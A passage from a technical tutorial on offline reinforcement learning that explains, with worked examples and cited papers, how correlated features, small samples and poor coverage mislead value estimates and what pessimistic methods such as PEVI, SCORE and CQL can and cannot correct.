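As long as the pool and the grass agree, the program earns 0.5 on average, the best possible. If z becomes independent of x, all four states are equally common and the program's average falls to 0, while a program with the correct weights would still earn 0.5. More records of the first two kinds would not change the weights.

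For any perfect fit, the estimate for dry grass and an empty pool is 2w₁ − 1, so the program acts correctly in the disagreement states only if w₁ is above one half. The minimum-norm solution has w₁ = 1/(1 + k²), which is above one half only if k is below 1. The estimate is 0.6 for k = 0.5, exactly 0 for k = 1, and −0.8 for k = 3. If the two features have sizes a and b, the estimate is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). In this simple setting, the squared size of a feature measures its *feature strength*, and the stronger feature determines the action when two features that agreed in the log disagree.

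Strength in this sense has nothing to do with causation, and it can depend on the choice of units. Counting the pool's visitors in units half as large doubles k without adding information. Redundant measurements have a similar effect. If four cameras each report z at its original size, the minimum-norm solution gives the grass and each camera a weight of 0.2, so the estimate for dry grass and an empty pool is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, the same as with k = 2. Rescaling every feature to the same size would turn the case with one large feature into a tie but would not change the case with four cameras.

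The result also depends on the starting weights. No record in the log moves the weights in the direction (k, −1), which raises one feature's weight and lowers the other's, so any difference between starting weights in this direction remains after training. From a start of (0.8, 0), gradient descent with k = 2 ends at (0.84, 0.08), which also fits the log perfectly but gives an estimate of 0.68 for dry grass and an empty pool. Two training runs on the same log can therefore both reach zero loss and still produce policies that act differently on the day the pool closes.

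A table would have eight entries, and the log determines four of them. The entries for the two disagreement states keep their initial values. If these are all zero, the two actions tie in those states, and pessimism would not break the tie because neither action has any records. When z is independent of x, the table earns 0.25 on average, whichever action the program takes in a tie, because watering gains as much on dry grass as it loses on soaked grass. This is better than the linear estimate's 0, but only because the linear estimate favors the wrong action in the unseen states and the table favors neither.

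As in the four-state problem, bootstrapping can carry the mistake back to an earlier decision. Suppose an earlier state, which has its own weights, offers a choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and a move to the state with soaked grass and a crowded pool. Suppose also that the log contains that move but no decision made after it. The move is worth 0, but its training target is 0.6, so the program chooses it over the sure 0.5, then waters the soaked lawn and loses 1.

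### When one record in a hundred disagrees

Now suppose that z differs from x in 1% of the records, spread evenly over the two disagreement states and the two actions. With k = 2, a perfect fit must satisfy both w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 and w₁ − 2w₂ = 1. Only the correct weights, (1, 0), satisfy both, so exact least squares finds them. In practice, learners usually add a penalty on large weights or stop training after a limited number of steps, and either can bring the error back.

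*Ridge regression* adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the average squared loss. Let c be the average of xz over the watering records, here 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Setting the derivatives to zero gives this estimate for watering dry grass beside an empty pool:

Q(s,1) = [ k²(1 − c²) − λ(k²c − 1) ] / [ (1 + λ)(k² + λ) − k²c² ]

The denominator is always positive, so for k = 2 the estimate is negative when

λ > k²(1 − c²) / (k²c − 1) = 0.1584 / 2.92 ≈ 0.054

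| Penalty λ | w₁ | w₂ | Estimate, dry and crowded | Estimate, dry and empty | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.0015 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.0097 |
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.97 | −0.20 | 0.0151 |

At λ = 0.10, the estimate accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the rewards for watering, yet it gives the wrong action in both disagreement states. Using the pool adds little error because only one record in a hundred contradicts it, while using the grass alone requires a larger weight. When k = 1, the two features are equally strong and no penalty reverses the action.

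Measurement error has the same effect as a penalty. Suppose the readings of x and 2z each contain an independent random error with variance σ². On a very large log, least squares without a penalty then gives the same weights as ridge regression with λ = σ². An error with a standard deviation of about 0.23 is enough to reverse the average estimate. With an error that small, the reading of x would still almost always show whether the grass is dry, because the two possible values of x are 2 apart.

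Stopping early causes trouble because gradient descent corrects different combinations of the weights at different speeds. These speeds are proportional to the eigenvalues of the matrix of average feature products, which for the watering records is

| | x | 2z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1.96 |
| 2z | 1.96 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 4.968, for the direction (0.44, 0.90), and 0.0319, for the direction (0.90, −0.44). Both weights rise along the first direction. Along the second, the weight on the grass rises and the weight on the pool falls. Gradient descent must move along the second direction to separate the features, and it does so about 156 times more slowly than along the first.

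With η = 0.05 and weights that start at zero, after ten steps the estimate for dry grass and a crowded pool is 0.99 and the average squared error has fallen from 1 to 0.024. The estimate for dry grass and an empty pool is still −0.55 at that point. It becomes positive only at step 147 and is 0.93 after 1,000 steps. Someone who stopped training when the loss seemed to level off would probably stop too soon. A longer log in which the features also disagreed in 1% of the entries would have the same eigenvalues and need as many steps.

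### How features come to agree

The hot weather in the lawn example is a common cause of both features. *InSpire* (2025), a paper on robot policies that act on camera images and instructions in ordinary language, describes this problem in terms of relevant and irrelevant factors. An expert's actions depend only on the relevant factors, such as an object's position. If an irrelevant factor is correlated with a relevant one in the training data, it is also correlated with the expert's action, and a policy that relies on it will fail where the correlation no longer holds.

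The way people collect data can produce such a correlation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that must take a book from a shelf. It should pull the book out horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically if another book does. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both motions, but each motion occurred more often with a particular background colour. When researchers tested the robot with the white background that had usually accompanied horizontal pulling, it succeeded in only 44% of the trials, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. After they rebalanced the demonstrations, it succeeded in 84%. The robot learned by imitation and had no value function, but the improvement supports the explanation that the mix of demonstrations had led it to associate the motion with the background.

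A behaviour policy can also create the agreement by visiting only some combinations of features. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, a program starts at one end of a maze and receives a green or purple signal. It must then reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The program always observes its location and can remember past observations, but it sees the signal only at the start.

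At first the program needs to remember the signal. But once it has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, its location alone indicates which goal is right. The policy creates this connection between location and signal, since a program moving at random through the same maze could be on either path after either signal.

Suau and colleagues define the problem using an intervention. A description of the state may leave out some variables, for example by including the location but not the signal. The policy confounds this description if the rewards or next states observed under the policy differ from those that would follow if someone set the described variables to the same values from outside. Under the best policy, arriving at the green goal always gives a reward of 1. If someone placed the program there regardless of the signal, the reward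 could be 1 or -1.

To find out whether programs forget the signal, the researchers trained them in the ordinary maze and tested them in one with a patch of ice in the middle, which made them slip from one path to the other. They first used PPO, an algorithm that trains only on records from its current policy. The program's return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as it settled on its two preferred paths, while its return in the ordinary maze stayed high. The researchers also changed the remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much the program's choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced choices at the upper right of the maze, where the program has to choose a goal. After 100,000 steps, it had no influence there and affected only the first move.

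DQN, which draws on a replay buffer of older transitions, performed optimally in both mazes when the buffer held 100,000 transitions. When it held only the latest 10,000, DQN did worse on ice. Comparing the two buffer sizes gives better evidence about the effect of the data than comparing DQN with PPO, since those two differ in many other ways. Continuing to take random actions in 10% of steps prevented the decline even with the small buffer, but random actions were not enough in another maze, where the program must fetch a key before it can open a door.

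These programs collected their own data, whereas an offline learner has only the combinations that the behaviour policy visited. A log from a single well-trained policy resembles the small buffer, and a log from many different policies resembles the large one. If a behaviour policy took the wrong path on 1% of its walks and stayed on it, the location and the signal would disagree in about 1% of the records from those paths, as the grass and the pool did. A more reliable policy would leave fewer such records, so a policy that behaves well can produce a log that is poor for learning, as in the four-state problem.

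*Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same phenomenon, lists five studies that reported evidence of it between 2018 and 2024. In one that Suau and colleagues also discuss, game-playing programs relied on the timer or on background clouds, which indicated progress through the game as long as the program always played the same way. Suau and colleagues tested only small mazes and leave open how common the problem is in realistic tasks. They also point out that a table avoids the problem because it cannot drop a variable. But a table trained on a narrow log would have no records to go by on the ice.

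### A perfect fit that ignores the state

The learner in the lawn example relied on a feature it should have ignored, but a learner can also ignore a feature it needs. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that must reach a given goal and that learn without a value function. For each logged action, training picks a state reached later in the same trajectory (a run of consecutive transitions), treats that state as the goal, and teaches the program to imitate the action.

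Ghugare and colleagues construct a small problem with numbered states and records from three behaviour policies. In every record whose goal is state 4, the action is "right", so a program that learns "if the goal is 4, go right" fits these records perfectly without using the current state. But going right from state 2 is not the best way to reach state 4. No record starts in state 2 with state 4 as the goal, so ignoring the current state does not increase the training loss.

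They then trained a network called the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the goal and the recent states and actions, on a similar problem with five states and two actions, "up" and "right". The test was to get from state 1 to state 4, which never occurred together in one logged trajectory. The correct first action was "up". The researchers ran the training ten times with different random seeds:

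- In three runs, the network learned to go up from state 1 whatever the goal, and it passed the test.
- In seven runs, it learned to go right for goal 4 whatever the state, and it failed.

The researchers confirmed this by changing the input the network seemed to ignore, and its output stayed the same. Both rules fit the log, so the random seed determined which one the network learned, much as the starting weights did in the lawn example. The three successful runs had not learned how state and goal together determine the action. When the researchers changed the log so that the best action in state 1 depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. In a larger problem with seven states, the network passed in all ten runs when ignoring the goal still gave the right answer, and in none after the researchers removed that shortcut.

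In larger mazes with new combinations of starts and goals, ten times as many transitions of the same kind barely improved the Decision Transformer, and extra layers made no difference. Bootstrapping helps here, unlike in the four-state problem. If one logged trajectory leads from state 2 to state 3 and another from state 3 to state 4, Q-learning with a table can pass the value of reaching state 4 back through state 3 to state 2. This requires a value estimate that distinguishes the states, so a network that has learned to ignore them would lose the benefit.

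### Which feature a network comes to rely on

A neural network has no fixed list of features with known sizes, so its preference between two correlated features is harder to predict. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, start from a known result for extremely wide networks. If such a network initially outputs zero and trains on the squared loss, its error splits into independent parts that shrink at different speeds:

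error in part i after time t = (initial error in part i) × e^(−ηρᵢt)

The eigenvalues ρᵢ come from a matrix that measures how strongly a training step on one example changes the output for another. The two directions in the lawn example behave in the same way, and a wide network has one such direction for each training output.

For a linear network and data that form clusters, Lim and colleagues prove that features associated with larger clusters tend to have larger eigenvalues when the clusters' average feature vectors have similar lengths. The network therefore learns them faster. These features also keep a larger influence after training has finished, provided that the examples within each cluster vary. In the simplest case, with clusters in perpendicular directions, the size of the final weight for a cluster is

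πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the length of its average feature vector, and V is the average variance within clusters. If V is zero, the share cancels and the weight is 1/m, however rare the cluster is. If V is positive, rarer clusters get smaller weights. The variance plays the part that measurement error and the ridge penalty played for the lawn. The formula also shows that fast learning and a large final weight need not go together, because a longer average vector speeds up learning but can reduce the final weight.

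Lim and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictability*, how well it matches the correct label, from its *availability*, how closely it aligns with the parts that a network learns fastest. They measured both in ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on two collections of photographs. In one, 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds appeared against their usual backgrounds. The network's test predictions most closely followed labels that were less predictable than the correct ones but more available. In a test with handwritten digits, they placed a small patch in the corner of most images of one class. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels increased its availability, as a larger k or more cameras would strengthen the pool feature.

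These were image classifiers, and the proofs cover only linear networks. But the squared loss is also the usual loss in value learning, and for a one-step task, fitting action values is ordinary regression. The results on speed should therefore carry over to tasks like the lawn example. The analysis does not cover bootstrapping, where the targets change during training.

Simplicity also matters when the features are the same size. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study inputs of many numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, so neither is useful alone. The third number is spurious but usually matches the label. A network with one hidden layer can use the third number directly but must combine the first two.

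They prove that the network learns the spurious feature first and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the common examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples contribute little to further learning, and the network's representation of the correct feature remains weak. If a small enough share of examples contradicts the spurious feature, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that agree with it and 0% on those that disagree. This happens even when there is enough data that the network would learn the correct rule if the spurious feature were absent.

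The proof requires that share to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule but retains the spurious one. This resembles the lawn example with 1% disagreement, where long training also recovers the right action. The details differ because their network is trained with the logistic loss, under which examples it already classifies confidently have little effect. Under the squared loss, an example stops contributing when its estimate reaches the target.

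*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares ways of further training language models on data with 10% or 90% spurious correlation. Performance often fell at the higher level, but not always. DPO, which learns from comparisons between answers, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad, were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while imitation of example answers was more robust in complex, context-heavy tasks. The exceptions may occur because such training starts from a model that already has useful features. In the lawn example, too, an initial bias towards the grass was enough to preserve the right action.

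## Small samples, coverage and what pessimism can correct

Errors due to chance shrink as records accumulate, unlike the errors in the earlier examples. When no more records are available, pessimism can often keep chance errors from changing which action is chosen. It helps less with correlated features, as the lawn example will show.

### Ten rivals with two records each

This constructed example has one state and eleven actions, and every reward is 0 or 1. The best action gives a reward of 1 half the time and has 1,000 records. Each of the other ten actions gives a reward of 1 only 40% of the time and has two records. The learner uses a table, so its estimate for each action is the average reward in that action's own records.

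The probability that a given rival has a reward of 1 in both its records is 0.4² = 0.16. The probability that none of the ten does is 0.84¹⁰ = 0.175, so in 82.5% of datasets at least one rival has an estimate of 1 and the greedy action is a rival. In nearly all the other datasets, some rival has an estimate of 0.5 from one success in two records, and the best action's average is about equally likely to fall just below or just above 0.5. Overall, the program chooses a rival in about 91% of datasets. The chosen rival's estimated reward is usually 1, but its true average is 0.4.

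Each estimate is correct on average, and the error comes from taking the maximum. A single rival would have a perfect record in only 16% of datasets, but with ten rivals, it is much more likely that at least one will.

Suppose the program subtracts 1/√n from each estimate, where n is the action's number of records. A rival's estimate of 1 falls to 0.29, while the best action's estimate falls from about 0.5 to about 0.47. The program therefore chooses the best action in practically every dataset. It could choose a rival only if the best action's 1,000 records averaged less than 0.33, which is about eleven standard deviations below the mean of that average.

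The penalty can reduce reward when the rarely tried action is really better. Suppose one rival action gives a reward of 1 in 90% of cases. With two records of that action, its penalised estimate is at most 0.29, so the program never takes it and loses an average reward of 0.4 per decision. With ten records, the program would take it in about nine datasets out of ten.

### Three sources of loss

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss of any learned policy into three parts. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps H and define the error of an estimate as

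ι(s,a) = expected value of [ r + V̂(s′) ] − Q̂(s,a)

Here V̂(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. The error ι is negative when the estimate Q̂ is too high. If π̂ is the learned policy and π* the best one, the loss from following π̂ is the sum of

- *spurious correlation*, which is minus the total of ι along the path that π̂ takes;
- *intrinsic uncertainty*, which is the total of ι along the path that π* takes;
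- *optimisation error*, which is the total amount by which Q̂ rates the actions of π* above those of π̂, in the states that π* visits.

The last part is never positive if the learned policy is greedy. For a dataset in which the program takes a rival with a perfect record, and the best action's average is exactly 0.5, the three parts are

0.6 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.1

The best action has a true value of 0.5 and the rival 0.4. The program estimates the best action's value correctly but overestimates the rival's by 0.6, so it rates the best action 0.5 below the rival.

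"Spurious correlation" here means a correlation between the choice of action and the error in that action's estimated value. Both depend on the same data, and the program is more likely to choose an action if the error makes it look better than it is. If the program chose its action without using the data, the errors in this example would average out to zero. The best policy does not depend on the data, so its choice of action is not correlated with the errors.

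Pessimism acts on the first part. Jin and colleagues' method, *pessimistic value iteration* (PEVI), works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the action values, subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a), clips the result to the range of possible values and takes the greedy action. The penalty qualifies as an *uncertainty quantifier* if, with high probability, it is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. In that case the penalised estimates are never too high, apart from the small chance that the penalty fails, and they are too low by at most 2Γ. The first part of the loss cannot then be positive, which leaves

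loss ≤ 2 × expected total of Γ along the path of π*

The bound includes no penalty for actions that the best policy avoids, so a log can cover those actions poorly without weakening the guarantee, as long as it covers the best policy's path well.

For a linear estimate, Jin and colleagues use the penalty

Γ(s,a) = β √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a) )

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the logged pairs plus λ times the identity matrix, and β sets the strength. The penalty is small if the log contains many feature vectors pointing in similar directions to φ(s,a), and large if it contains few. In a table, where each pair has its own feature, it becomes β/√(n + λ), which is nearly the penalty used on the ten rivals.

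The proof assumes that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the known features, a much stronger condition than linear action values. It also assumes that each logged reward and next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The fire brigade's log violates this assumption because it omits the size of the fire. Under these assumptions, if the logged trajectories cover the best policy's path, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories. No method can have a better worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

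### Pessimism with neural networks

A neural network has no fixed matrix Λ from which to calculate its uncertainty. *SCORE*, a method that Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trains five value networks and uses the standard deviation of their estimates, u(s,a), as a measure of uncertainty. The target for network i is

y = r + γ Qᵢ(s′,a′) − β u(s,a)

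with Qᵢ(s′,a′) taken from a slowly updated copy of that network. Because the penalty enters the target, bootstrapping carries it back to earlier decisions. A separate policy network learns to choose actions for which the lowest of the five estimates is high. Early in training it must also stay close to the logged actions, since the five networks do not yet provide a reliable measure of uncertainty. The method gradually relaxes this requirement.

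Deng and colleagues tested SCORE on 15 D4RL datasets from three simulated robots, with five training runs on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, SCORE averaged 77.0. CQL averaged 70.5, and PBRL, another method that penalises disagreement between networks, averaged 76.6. The reported standard deviations are 2.0 to 2.5 points, so the difference between SCORE and PBRL is too small to mean much. However, SCORE trained about three times as fast as PBRL. Three datasets account for more than four fifths of SCORE's lead over CQL.

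Removing parts of the method gives better evidence about why it works. Without the uncertainty penalty, value estimates rose and performance dropped sharply on one dataset from a two-legged walking robot. Without the requirement to stay near the logged actions, the measured uncertainty climbed rapidly and then fluctuated on a dataset from a single policy. Too strong a penalty drove the value estimates far below zero and produced a poor policy.

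These experiments provide little evidence about lucky rewards because, as Deng and colleagues point out, the simulated robots are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The gains are more likely to come from lower estimates for actions and states with few or no records.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which dates from 2020, reduces high estimates without measuring uncertainty. In its usual form for a small set of actions, it adds a term to the squared loss:

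L_CQL = L + α × average of [ log Σ exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) ]

The average runs over the logged pairs (s,a), and the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The logarithm is dominated by the highest estimates, so minimising the term pushes those down while pushing up the estimates of the logged actions. For a table with fixed targets, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s,a) = average target − (α/2) [ p(a)/μ(a) − 1 ]

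where μ(a) is the action's share of the records in that state and p(a) is exp Q(s,a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions. The reduction is large for an action that has a high estimate but few records.

In a fairly typical dataset from the opening example, two rivals succeeded twice, five succeeded once and three never succeeded. With α = 0.05, CQL lowers the estimates of the two lucky rivals from 1 to about −0.25 and raises the best action's estimate from 0.50 to 0.52. This restores the right choice, but the values are no longer sensible predictions of reward.

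### What pessimism does in the lawn example

In the lawn example, every logged state has the feature vector (1, k) or (−1, −k). The gradient of the squared loss is a sum of logged feature vectors multiplied by numbers, and so is the gradient of CQL's extra term. If both actions' weights start at zero, each action's weights stay proportional to (1, k) throughout training, and the difference between the two estimates has the form

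Q(s,1) − Q(s,0) = c (x + k²z)

where c is a number that depends on the data and on α. In the logged states, z = x and the difference is c(1 + k²)x, so the choices are correct there only if c is positive. In the disagreement states, z = −x and the difference is c(1 − k²)x. When k is above 1, a positive c makes both choices wrong. CQL can alter c, but no value of c gives the correct action in all four states.

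With k = 2 and α = 1, CQL shrinks the difference in estimated value between watering and doing nothing when the grass is dry, from 1 to 0.67 if the pool is crowded and from −0.6 to −0.40 if it is empty. If the behaviour policy had chosen correctly in 95% of the records, CQL would instead widen these differences to 1.32 and −0.79, because it raises the estimates of commonly logged actions. The program would then favour its chosen action more strongly in both cases, including when the pool is empty and that action is wrong.

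The linear uncertainty penalty at least identifies the disagreement states. With λ = 1 and 500 records per action, the square root in the penalty is 0.045 in a logged state and 1.79 in a disagreement state. Adding more records of the same kind moves the logged-state value closer to zero but doesn't change the disagreement-state value. If the features disagreed in 1% of the records, the disagreement-state value would be only 0.43 and would keep falling as the log grew.

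But the behaviour policy tried both actions equally often in the same states, so the penalty lowers both estimates equally and doesn't change which is higher. The program still makes the wrong choice in both disagreement states. If β were above about 0.9, clipping the estimates at the lowest possible reward, −1, would produce a tie in both states, so the program would no longer favour the wrong action but still couldn't identify the right one.

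The result changes if the value of doing nothing is fixed at 0 in the learner, which then needs to estimate and penalise only the value of watering. The table uses β = 0.5.

| Grass | Pool | Estimate for watering | After the penalty | Choice | Reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | crowded | 1.00 | 0.98 | water | 1 | 1 |
| soaked | empty | −1.00 | −1.02 | do nothing | 0 | 0 |
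| dry | empty | −0.60 | −1.49 | do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| soaked | crowded | 0.60 | −0.29 | do nothing | 0 | 0 |

When all four states are equally common, the average reward rises from 0 to 0.25, half of what the correct policy earns. The penalty prevents the loss on soaked grass but adds no evidence that the dry grass needs water.

Jin and colleagues' three parts of the loss explain the difference. Without a penalty, the loss is 1 in each disagreement state. On soaked grass the program takes an action whose value it overestimates by 1.6, and this error counts as spurious correlation. On dry grass it underestimates the best action by 1.6, which counts as intrinsic uncertainty. In both cases an optimisation error of −0.6 brings the total to 1. Pessimism can remove the loss from spurious correlation, but removing the loss from intrinsic uncertainty requires information that the log doesn't contain.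 Their guarantee still applies, with suitable scaling, but its bound for the dry lawn stays large however long the log becomes.

SCORE computes its penalty only at logged state-action pairs and trains its policy only in logged states. In a one-step task, it would therefore never measure the disagreement between its networks in a state missing from the log.

### Good feature coverage and growing errors

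The log in the lawn example lacks *feature coverage* because it contains no feature vectors in the direction that separates the grass from the pool. With a correct linear model, no bootstrapping and feature vectors in every direction, ordinary least squares finds the right weights once the log is long enough. These conditions may not be enough for a task with many steps.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that offline RL can still require very large samples when the features and coverage are good. They assume *realizability*, which means that the features can represent the action values of every policy exactly. They also assume the best possible feature coverage, so the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average feature products is 1/d, the maximum for d features of bounded size. Even so, for some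 tasks with H steps, any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value with reasonable accuracy.

The construction is easiest to follow with d = 8 and H = 20. Each step has four ordinary states, which the log covers evenly, and one hub state, which never appears in the log. The policy under evaluation starts in a hub and moves to the next hub at each step. Taking the first action in any ordinary state also leads to the next hub. A hub's feature vector is half the sum of the four ordinary states' feature vectors for that action, so when the four estimates are equal, the hub's estimate is twice as large as each of them.

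That doubling is correct for the true values, but it also doubles errors. An error in one hub's estimate enters the targets of all four ordinary states at the step before. Since the error is the same in all four, the hub at that step has twice the error. The error doubles 19 times between the last step and the first, which multiplies it by more than 500,000.

The rewards at the last ordinary states are 1 or −1, with a mean of either 0 or about one millionth. The policy is worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. To tell the cases apart, a learner needs on the order of 4²⁰ (about a trillion) records. The result extends to choosing actions. If the learner must first choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and this task, it has to know which case holds to choose well. Pessimism doesn't remove the need for those records, because the bound applies to every method.

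The weak point in the assumptions is that records can cover every feature direction without including any state that the policy visits. A smaller constructed example takes this to the extreme. State A has feature value γ, gives no reward and leads to state B. State B has feature value 1, gives an unknown reward r at each step and leads back to itself. A single weight of r/(1 − γ) represents both values exactly. If the log contains only state A, the bootstrapped equation is

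γw = 0 + γw

which every w satisfies. Fitted Q-iteration would keep whatever weight it started with, and an infinite log would not reveal r.

Wang and colleagues analyse two conditions under which least squares works. One is a small *distribution shift*, meaning that the feature vectors the policy meets at the next step resemble those in the log. They measure the mismatch at each step by a number that is at least 1, and their bound on the squared error contains the product of these numbers. Over 20 steps, the product is about 6.7 if each number is 1.1 and more than one million if each is 2. The other condition is *completeness*, meaning that the features can represent the true values and every target that bootstrapping could produce from a linear estimate. Under this second condition, least squares also needs adequate feature coverage.

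In a follow-up, *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021), Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether such error growth occurs in practice. They used features from neural networks already trained on the same task, which should have made linear estimation comparatively easy, and varied how far the logged data departed from the policy under evaluation. Errors still grew substantially, and estimation was stable only when the distribution shift was very mild. Good features for a task are therefore not enough to prevent error growth. Because the features were learned, the experiments cannot separate the growth caused by imperfect features from the growth caused by the mechanism in the theorem.

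### Records from states that no policy reaches

Requiring the log to cover states and actions, rather than just features, rules out the missing hubs. *Concentrability* formalizes this by requiring that, for every policy and every step, the probability of reaching a state-action pair (s,a) is at most C times the pair's share μ(s,a) of the log. If C is small, any pair that some policy often reaches must also be common in the data.

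Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) showed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that this condition and realizability together are still not enough. In their main example, C is at most 16 and the learner knows that the correct value function is one of two candidates. Yet the number of records the learner needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large.

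The program makes one decision, at the start. Action 1 leads to a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a large group of intermediate states, which then leads on to one of the end states X and Y. The log also contains intermediate states that no policy can reach, and these lead to Y or to another end state, Z. Nothing marks which intermediate states are reachable. X pays 1 and Y pays 0 per step, but the log has no records of the reward in Z. There are two versions of the task:

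| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Reachable states: probability of leading to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Unreachable states: probability of leading to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| All logged intermediate states: share leading to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| All logged intermediate states: share leading to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 1, up to a common factor | 3/8 | 3/8 |
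| Value of action 2, up to the same factor | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Best action | 1 | 2 |

If the log contained only reachable states, the learner could count how often they led to X and choose correctly. But the log also contains unreachable states, which make the totals identical in both versions. The learner can then distinguish the versions only through intermediate states that appear more than once, for instance as the result of action 2 in one record and the starting point of another. Such repeats are rare when there are very many states. A program that could act could distinguish the versions by trying action 2 a few times.

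Foster and colleagues call this *over-coverage* and describe the resulting link between reachable and unreachable states as a spurious correlation. Che's "spurious data", such as the records of the cleaning robot on a shelf, are of this kind. Here the learner cannot tell which transitions are relevant to its decision. Unlike the learner in the lawn example, it isn't relying on the wrong feature, because the correct value function within each version is the same for reachable and unreachable states.

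Foster and colleagues give a second construction, for data from a mixture of policies, to answer the objection that real logs come from policies acting in the task and so contain only reachable states. It arranges the intermediate states in layers and makes Z reachable, but only with a tiny probability. The misleading records now come from states that are common in the log but unlikely at the time when the decision matters. The required number of records again grows with the number of states, unless it is exponential in C or in the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ). This result is somewhat weaker, since it may not apply to a log with small C on a short task.

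Both constructions violate completeness. Bootstrapping from one version's value function with the other version's transitions gives different targets for reachable and unreachable states, so a complete set of candidates would need a function for every possible division of the states, far more than the two correct functions.

Golowich and Moitra proved a positive result under such a condition in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024). They assume that the linear features can represent every bootstrapped target from a linear estimate, up to an error ε called the *inherent Bellman error*. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a policy at least as good as any policy that the log covers well, up to statistical error and a term proportional to √ε. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the √ε scaling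 in general.

This extends the kind of guarantee Jin and colleagues gave. Linear rewards and transitions imply that ε is zero, but ε can also be zero in tasks without linear transitions. As with PEVI, the log needs to cover only the policy that the result is compared with. The guarantee is therefore of little use in the lawn example. The features there represent the rewards exactly, so ε is zero, but a log in which the pool and the grass always agree doesn't cover the comparison policy's decisions in states where they disagree.

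### Good policies from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also produce a good policy for reasons that have little to do with accurate action values. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in many standard datasets with zeros or with the negatives of the true rewards. Offline learners often still learned policies that performed well and behaved safely under the true rewards.

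The opening example shows how this can happen. If every recorded reward is replaced by 0, subtracting 1/√n gives the best action an estimate of −0.03 and each other action −0.71. The program chooses the best action because that action has the most records. If the rewards are negated instead, the program is set to minimize the true reward, but it still chooses the best action. That action gets about −0.53, while even an action that never succeeded gets −0.71.

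In longer tasks, a pessimistic learner also avoids actions that lead to states with few records, because the low estimates for those states reduce the estimated value of reaching them. Li and colleagues attribute the good results to this tendency together with a favourable bias in the data. For example, if a walking robot's recordings end whenever it falls, a policy that stays among well-recorded states will tend to keep the robot upright, whatever reward the learner receives. They also prove that, under suitable conditions on the data, such a learner can find a nearly optimal policy from incorrect rewards.

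The bias in the data has to favour good actions. If one of the actions rewarded 40% of the time has the 1,000 records and the action rewarded half the time has only two, the same penalty makes the program choose the worse action in almost every dataset, even with the true rewards. So on benchmarks whose data mostly come from competent behaviour, a program can score highly even if its value function has learned nothing correct about the reward.

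## How to check a dataset and a learned value function

Benchmark scores therefore cannot replace direct examination of the log and the value estimates. Examining the log comes first because its gaps determine which states to test.

### Count the feature combinations for each action

In this constructed version of the lawn example, the behaviour policy watered only when the grass and the pool agreed, but it sometimes did nothing in all four states. The log has 1,000 records:

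| Grass | Pool | Watered | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | crowded | 250 | 125 |
| soaked | empty | 250 | 125 |
| dry | empty | 0 | 125 |
| soaked | crowded | 0 | 125 |

The log has no record of watering when the features disagree, and the program needs an estimate for that case. Only separate counts for each action reveal this gap, because across the whole log the features disagree in a quarter of the records and every combination of their values appears.

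Counting the records for each combination of feature values becomes impractical with many features. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and most will have no records. The covariance matrix gives a shorter summary. For each pair of features, it holds the average product of their deviations from their means. Each eigenvalue of the matrix is the variance of one weighted sum of the features. If an eigenvalue is zero, that sum never varied, so the log has no evidence about the effect of changing it.

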